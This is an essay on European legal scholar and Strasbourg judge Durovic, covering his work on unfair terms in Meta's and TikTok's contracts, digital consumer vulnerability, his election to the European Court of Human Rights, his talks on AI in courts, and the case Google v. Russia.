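In March 2022 Durovic gave an online talk at the European University Institute. According to EUI's *The Unfair Contract Terms Directive* (2022), he asked whether a directive written in 1993, before most people had used the internet, could still control the terms of social media platforms. He and J. Poon developed the talk into a 2023 article in the *Journal of Consumer Policy*, using disputes over Meta and TikTok as examples.

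The Meta material covers several disputes under different laws. In 2019 a Paris court ruled for the French consumer group UFC-Que Choisir against Facebook, partly because words such as "notably", "for example" and "may" left users unable to tell what the company could do with their data. In 2021 BEUC and eight of its members complained that WhatsApp, which Meta owns, had changed its privacy policy without explaining the consequences. The complaint ended in March 2023, when WhatsApp promised the Commission and national authorities, among other things, that users would be able to reject future changes as easily as accept them. By then the Irish data protection authority had found that Facebook and Instagram did not explain clearly on what legal ground they used people's data. Its decision, which imposed fines of €390 million, was based on the GDPR, not on unfair terms law.

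BEUC also brought the main complaint against TikTok, in February 2021. It objected to unclear terms, policies that were missing in some national languages and hard for children to understand, and the control TikTok reserved for itself. In June 2022 TikTok made commitments, including one to show the price of its virtual coins in the user's own currency. Neither BEUC complaint therefore produced a judgment on whether the terms were fair, so the authors have to assess that themselves.

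No user negotiates these terms, so the fairness test of the 1993 directive applies to them, and the main issue is imbalance. TikTok's users grant it a perpetual, irrevocable licence over the videos they make, and TikTok can pass that licence on to others. The Paris court had found the same wording unfair in Facebook's terms because users got nothing equivalent in return.

TikTok's limit on its liability is another example. It caps a claim at €100 or what the user has paid TikTok in the previous twelve months, whichever is higher. A user who provides only data has paid nothing, so her limit is €100. A court probably would not enforce the cap, but a user who reads it may decide that a claim is not worth the trouble. Facebook had dropped a nearly identical $100 cap after talks with the Commission. Durovic and Poon infer that the directive's annex of terms that *may* be unfair does little to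 deter companies.

The directive's age shows when terms change. It was designed mainly for contracts that are performed soon after they are made, while a social media account can last for years. Under TikTok's terms, anyone who kept using the app after a change had accepted it, and anyone who disagreed had to stop using it. The terms did not instruct users who disagreed to delete their accounts, so they might stop watching videos and still be bound by a contract.

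Price is a harder question. Viewers buy gifts for people who post videos, TikTok converts the gifts into "Diamonds", and the recipients exchange the Diamonds for dollars. TikTok alone sets both rates and can end the scheme. The directive exempts clearly worded prices from review, but its annex treats some powers to change a contract unilaterally as possibly unfair. Durovic and Poon would resolve this conflict by declaring that a price term is not plain if it sets no clear price or rate, so that a court could review it.

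### Shorter terms or forbidden terms

Durovic and Poon consider letting companies adapt the law's protection to each customer, as Ariel Porat and Lior Strahilevitz had proposed in 2014. An impulsive shopper returns more goods than a careful one, and under uniform rules the careful shopper helps to pay for those returns. With personal data, a seller could give each of them different rights at a different price. Durovic and Poon first present personalised terms as their own solution but then argue against replacing the standard protections with them. Their objection is sound, because users who do not know their rights cannot bargain over them, and a platform that knows their weaknesses would have even more power.

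They keep a modest form of personalisation. TikTok knows a user's age and country from sign-up, so it could automatically show a 14-year-old in Portugal a simple version in Portuguese.

For everyone else, they propose a limit of 5,000 words. TikTok's terms had 11,698 words and Google's had 4,099. A standard summary of up to 500 words would set out the consumer's main rights. Platforms would have to give 14 days' notice of changes (Facebook already gave 30), highlight the altered clauses and remind users that they can close their accounts.

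The word limit looks like the least useful of these ideas. One study found that more than twice as many people read a shortened version to the end, but 5,000 words is still long to read on a phone. A language model can now summarise 12,000 words in seconds, which solves much of the problem of length without a new law, although it doesn't give the user any power to change the document.

A better proposal is to turn the annex into a blacklist of terms that are always unfair, which would protect consumers who don't read their contracts. Durovic and Poon argue that companies now risk little by using a suspect term, because at worst a court will refuse to enforce it. That was truer before the 2019 reform, which introduced fines for unfair terms. But the reform lets states limit the fines to terms that national law already blacklists or that a trader keeps using after a final decision against them.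 An EU blacklist would close that loophole, which is a stronger argument for it than the one Durovic and Poon give. They also cite *Pereničová* for the idea that using a blacklisted term would be an unfair commercial practice, although that judgment dealt with the reverse question.

Much of the article's evidence comes from BEUC's complaints. Durovic has worked as a consultant for BEUC, according to his profile in *The New Shapes of Digital Vulnerability in European Private Law* (edited by Crea and De Franceschi, 2024).

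### Is every consumer vulnerable online?

In the same volume, *The New Shapes of Digital Vulnerability in European Private Law*, Durovic and Eleni Kaprou, a specialist in consumer vulnerability at Queen Mary University of London, discuss the directive on which he wrote his thesis. Their chapter is on digital vulnerability, the idea that the design of digital markets can make any consumer vulnerable, not only groups such as children. One of its headings refers to the "façade of the average consumer", and the last before the conclusion is an appeal to recognise consumers' vulnerability.

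The 2005 directive protects groups whose age, infirmity or credulity makes them especially easy to influence, if the trader could reasonably foresee this. Supporters of the newer idea look at the relationship between buyer and seller instead. A well-educated woman of forty belongs to no vulnerable group, but if the company behind a shopping app has learned from her data that she buys on impulse after midnight, and saves its countdown offers for that hour, it has an advantage over her that no shopkeeper had. The average consumer test works badly here because it is based on how a typical person would react to a practice that the company designed for one particular person.

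Some scholars would therefore presume that all consumers are vulnerable online, while CERRE would keep the average consumer as the standard. Catalina Goanta of Utrecht University, writing for Oxford Law Blogs, describes vulnerability as the law's traditional way to "see" those most in need of protection. If everyone is vulnerable, the term no longer distinguishes a child or a person with dementia from the woman with the shopping app, though they may need more protection than she does.

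A personal test would have a different drawback, because an authority would need to know a great deal about a user to show that a practice exploited her weakness. A company with a duty not to exploit her would also have a reason to collect even more data. Rules about design avoid both problems. For example, a regulator can ban an app from timing its offers to moments when users have poor self-control, without deciding who counts as vulnerable. Courts could keep using the average consumer test for ordinary advertising, where everyone sees the same thing.

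### The Digital Fairness Act

The Commission may propose rules of this kind in the Digital Fairness Act, its planned reform of consumer law for digital markets. Durovic describes himself in his CV as "Principal academic advisor" to the Commission's law reform project on digital fairness, but does not say what the work involved or which recommendations were his.

The project began with a review of existing consumer law. The Commission consulted the public from November 2022 to February 2023 and published its report, the *Fitness Check of EU Consumer Law on Digital Fairness*, on 3 October 2024, less than three weeks after Durovic became a judge. A second consultation, on the new Act, ran from July to October 2025. The Commission's work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text, so traders will not have to follow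 any new rules for some time.

The planned subjects include manipulative and addictive design, unfair personalisation and the protection of minors. They are closer to Durovic's work on emotions and vulnerability than to his proposals on standard terms. A ban on unfair personalisation could cover the case of the sad woman's coat, whether the app listened to her voice or only read her messages, as long as the drafters do not copy the AI Act's definition of emotion recognition.

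## Human rights, AI and the Strasbourg court, from 2024

Durovic came to human rights through private law, the law of contracts, property, family and inheritance. In 2022 and 2023 he took part in an Italian research project on private law and human rights. He also edited a book on the subject with Cristina Poncibò of the University of Turin, *The European Convention on Human Rights and Private Law*, which Hart published in November 2024. His curriculum vitae lists the book as *Private Law, Rule of Law and the European Court of Human Rights*, which is now the title of its introduction.

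### A quarrel over an inheritance

The Convention binds states, so nobody can take a neighbour, an employer or a social network to Strasbourg. A human right affects a private dispute indirectly, through the laws a state makes and the way its courts apply them. The Court developed this idea in *Marckx v. Belgium* (1979), a case about the weaker family and inheritance rights of children born outside marriage. According to the encyclopedia entry *Human Rights and Fundamental Rights (ChFR and ECHR)* (Max-EuP 2012), this was the Court's first case on domestic rules of private law. The Court held that a state may have to take active steps to secure people's rights, as well as not interfere with them. Lawyers call these duties positive obligations.

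A later Belgian case shows how this works between private parties. Astrid Vermeire's parents had not married, so when her grandparents died without wills, Belgian law gave everything to her two cousins. She sued the cousins and lost on appeal. In 1991 the Strasbourg court held that the Belgian courts should have given her a share of her grandfather's estate, because he had died after the *Marckx* judgment. Although the dispute was between relatives, Belgium had violated the Convention and had to compensate her.

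Most chapters in Durovic and Poncibò deal with south-eastern Europe, on topics such as property claims in Albania and slow courts in Slovenia. Two are close to Durovic's own field. Branka Babović Vuksanović writes about collective actions by consumers in Serbia, and Darko Spasevski asks whether consumer rights are becoming human rights. The Convention has no article on consumers, so in Strasbourg a consumer must rely on a general right, such as the right to a fair trial or to property.

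The curriculum vitae also lists a 2024 Oxford University Press book by Durovic alone, *Regulation of the Artificial Intelligence and Protection of Fundamental Rights*, but it does not seem to have come out. He gave a public lecture in Athens on 31 May 2024 under almost the same title. The law school's poster, *Regulating AI and Protection of Fundamental Rights* (2024), gives only the subject, time and place.

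### Three lists of candidates

Each state that has ratified the Convention nominates three candidates for its seat on the Court. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, whose members come from national parliaments, elects one of them. Article 21 of the Convention requires candidates to be of high moral character and either to have the qualifications for high judicial office or to be legal scholars of recognised competence. An Assembly committee interviews the candidates and makes a recommendation. Before it met the Serbian candidates in September 2023, it heard from the chairman of an advisory panel of experts, according to the Assembly's *Synopsis of the meeting held in Paris on 25 September 2023*.

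Durovic was not among the nine people who answered the Serbian justice ministry's call for applications in January 2023. A five-member commission tested the applicants' English and French and interviewed seven of them. It chose Vladimir Marinkov, a Belgrade lawyer, Nataša Plavšić, a judge of the Constitutional Court, and Branko Rakić, a law professor. The Assembly's committee recommended rejecting the list because not all the candidates met the requirements of Article 21, but it named no one in its report. The Assembly rejected the list on 9 October 2023.

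In December Serbia sent a revised list that replaced Rakić with Silvija Panović-Đurić, an official at the EU's delegation in Belgrade. The Georgian broadcaster 1TV reported in *MP Mikanadze partakes in ECHR judges' election committee meeting* (2024) that the committee unanimously rejected this list on 8 January. But the committee's own report, published by the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, records only that it postponed its decision. Serbia later explained that one candidate had withdrawn, presumably Panović-Đurić, the only one of the three missing from the final list.

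The Serbian commission reopened the call and asked whether it could shorten the application period from 30 days to 15. Seven people applied, including Durovic, and on 5 March 2024 the commission chose him, Marinkov and Plavšić. The committee interviewed all three on 11 June and recommended Durovic "by an overwhelming majority". On 26 June he won 105 of the 155 votes, with 38 for Marinkov and 12 for Plavšić, according to PACE's *Election of a Judge to the European Court of Human Rights* (2024). He needed 78 to be elected. His non-renewable nine-year term began on 16 September.

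Both rivals had more conventional backgrounds. Plavšić was already a constitutional judge. Marinkov reported about 3,000 cases as an attorney, about 50 of them before the Constitutional Court, and had worked on several applications to Strasbourg. Durovic had sat as an arbitrator but had never been a judge. The human rights section of his CV, published by the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, listed university courses, second place in a mock Strasbourg hearing in 2007, and help with several cases at King's legal clinic. He had also advised the World Bank, the European Commission and the German development agency GIZ on access to justice and the training of judges.

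He mainly argued that AI and other new technologies affect the rights to a fair trial, an effective remedy, private life and freedom from discrimination. This argument is little preparation for much of the Court's ordinary work, such as complaints about detention or prison conditions. It is more useful in disputes about online platforms, and one of those came before him within a year.

### AI in the courtroom

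On 31 January 2025 the Court devoted its annual seminar for senior judges to AI, and Durovic moderated the session on fair trials and discrimination. In the published proceedings, *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Judge Saadet Yüksel notes that the Court had not yet heard a case directly about AI and that the discussion was not meant to foreshadow how it would decide one. In his own talks, Durovic likewise speaks for himself and not for the Court.

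He gave a talk titled "AI and fundamental rights in digital era: friends or foes?" at a conference at the Court on 24 April 2025. The title is similar to the subtitle of his 2021 article on trade in data. The programme, the European Court of Human Rights' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025), gives only the talk's title. On 24 June 2025, at a conference on the future of the Convention system, he spoke about what courts stand to gain and lose by using AI. The Council of Europe's *The system of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) includes the full talk.

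He begins with efficiency, arguing that courts are overloaded and that software can review documents and search case law while lawyers concentrate on analysis. He cites *Lawyer Partners v. Slovakia*, in which the Strasbourg court supported a company that wanted to file its claims electronically instead of printing millions of pages. The example is less encouraging than he suggests, because the company was pursuing tens of thousands of people for unpaid radio licence fees, and electronic filing also makes it cheaper to sue consumers in bulk.

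Durovic argues that AI could also help courts treat similar cases alike, and that people who can foresee the outcome may not bring hopeless complaints. He mentions a 2016 study in which a program predicted the Court's judgments with 79% accuracy. But the program worked from the text of finished judgments, especially the statement of facts, which the Court had written. Predicting the outcome of a pending case from the applicant's own papers is harder.

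He also sees a danger in consistency, since a system may choose the most common past outcome and miss what is unusual about the case. This fault is serious in a program that only matches patterns in old judgments and less so in a current language model, though that may also lean towards the usual answer.

The risks Durovic discusses include theft of court data, the cost of the systems, and reduced access to justice for people without the internet or digital skills. He also worries that the developers, who choose how a system behaves, are unelected and may not be independent.

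His best-known objection to AI judgments is that they lack explanation. "A judgment that cannot be explained is a judgment that cannot be accepted", he says. This objection has quickly become dated, because language models now write fluent reasons for almost any result. But those reasons may not be what produced the result, so a losing party could refute all of them without addressing the real cause.

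He is more original on appeals, where he asks what happens if one AI judge reviews another built on the same model. If a model misreads a clause in a tenant's lease and orders her eviction, a second copy will probably misread it the same way, and her appeal will do little good. A different model might catch the error, but Durovic wants other judges to review any decision that someone challenges.

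He concludes that AI should assist judges, not replace them. The Court's registry, the staff who prepare its cases, takes the same view, but its plans show how hard it is to separate assisting from replacing. At the same conference Klaudiusz Ryngielewicz, a director in the registry, described a future online application form. An applicant would complete it in her own language, and AI could translate and summarise it and classify her complaints. A lawyer would check the result against the file before it went to a judge.

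The AI would not formally decide anything, but if its summary left out one of the applicant's complaints and a busy lawyer did not notice, nobody would rule on that complaint. Veronika Fikfak of University College London asked what to expect from the "human-in-the-loop". Durovic calls for transparency, continuous evaluation and human oversight, but does not say how much of a file the human has to read.

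Durovic later spoke on a broader subject in Belgrade. His keynote on 29 October 2026, at a conference on 20 years of Serbia's constitution, covered the evolution of European human rights law and the Court's role, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Court judges address conference on 20 years of Serbia's Constitution* (2026). His colleagues Lətif Hüseynov and Diana Kovatcheva spoke on panels that covered AI.

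### Google against Russia

Judges do not represent the states that nominated them, and Durovic hears cases from many countries. At least two have involved technology companies and Russia, which left the Convention in September 2022 but remains answerable to the European Court of Human Rights for what it did before then. In April 2025 he sat on a three-judge committee that struck out a complaint by the messaging service Telegram without ruling on free expression. He was also one of the seven judges who ruled on free expression in *Case of Google LLC and Others v. Russia* (2025), decided on 8 July.

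The case began in September 2021, when Russia's telecommunications regulator told Google LLC, the American company that runs YouTube, to block eight videos and channels. Google blocked five for users in Russia but refused to block the others, including a video that supported the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. A Moscow court fined it 7.2 billion roubles, about €87 million.

The court had set the first fine at 5% of the combined Russian revenue of four Google companies, although only Google LLC was a party. Google LLC's own revenue in Russia was 40 million roubles, so 5% would have been 2 million. In 2022, the court imposed a second fine of 21 billion roubles over videos about the war in Ukraine. This time it justified combining the companies' revenue by citing YouTube's terms of service, which mention "Affiliated Entities".

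A second dispute arose after Google suspended the accounts of Tsargrad, a Russian television channel whose owner was under US and EU sanctions. Google's contracts with the channel allowed suspension where the law required it, and sent disputes to courts in California and England. Tsargrad sued in Moscow under a new law that gave Russian courts exclusive jurisdiction over disputes involving sanctioned Russians. It won an order to restore the accounts, with a penalty of 100,000 roubles a day that doubled every week. Without a limit, the penalty would have passed a billion roubles a day in the fifteenth week. An appeal court capped the total at a billion roubles for the first nine months.

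Google restored access the day after it learned of the appeal ruling, but not the channel's ability to earn money from advertising. A bailiff appointed an expert without telling Google, received his report a day later, and transferred a billion roubles to Tsargrad. The channel announced that it would use the money to support the invasion of Ukraine.

The Strasbourg court found that Russia had violated both freedom of expression and the right to a fair trial. The Russian courts had fined Google for not removing the videos without examining whether the content was true or what harm it could do. In the Tsargrad dispute, the penalties bore no relation to any harm the channel had suffered, and the courts had not adequately explained why they had jurisdiction. As in the Belgian inheritance case, the dispute was between two private parties, and the state was responsible for how its courts had treated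 one of them, in this case one of the world's largest companies.

Durovic's academic work was mostly about protecting users from such companies, an aim that can conflict with protecting the companies' freedom of expression. McGonagle (2025), of the University of Amsterdam, places the judgment in a growing line of cases on platforms' right to that freedom. If the right covers a platform's choice of what to host, a law that made YouTube restore wrongly deleted accounts would interfere with it, and the state would have to justify the law.

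Muraca, of the University of Bologna, warns that the Court's reasoning could, in democracies, weaken protection of free expression against abuses by platforms. He draws on a separate opinion by Judge Darian Pavli, who presided and agreed with the result. According to Strasbourg Observers (2025), a blog about the Court, Pavli's opinion reopens the question of whether large platforms resemble public forums and owe their users more.

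The risk is real but limited. The Convention allows restrictions on expression that are necessary in a democratic society, and Russia lost largely because its penalties were enormous and its courts gave no proper reasons. A law that set moderate fines and let platforms argue their side in court would be much easier to defend. The EU already requires platforms to give users reasons for removing a post, and nothing in the Russian case suggests that such a duty would violate the Convention.

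The chamber unanimously found violations of both rights, according to EU Law Live's *Google v. Russia*, so Durovic supported those findings. He is not known to have written an opinion of his own. The judges deliberate in private, so outsiders cannot tell which parts of the reasoning, if any, came from him.
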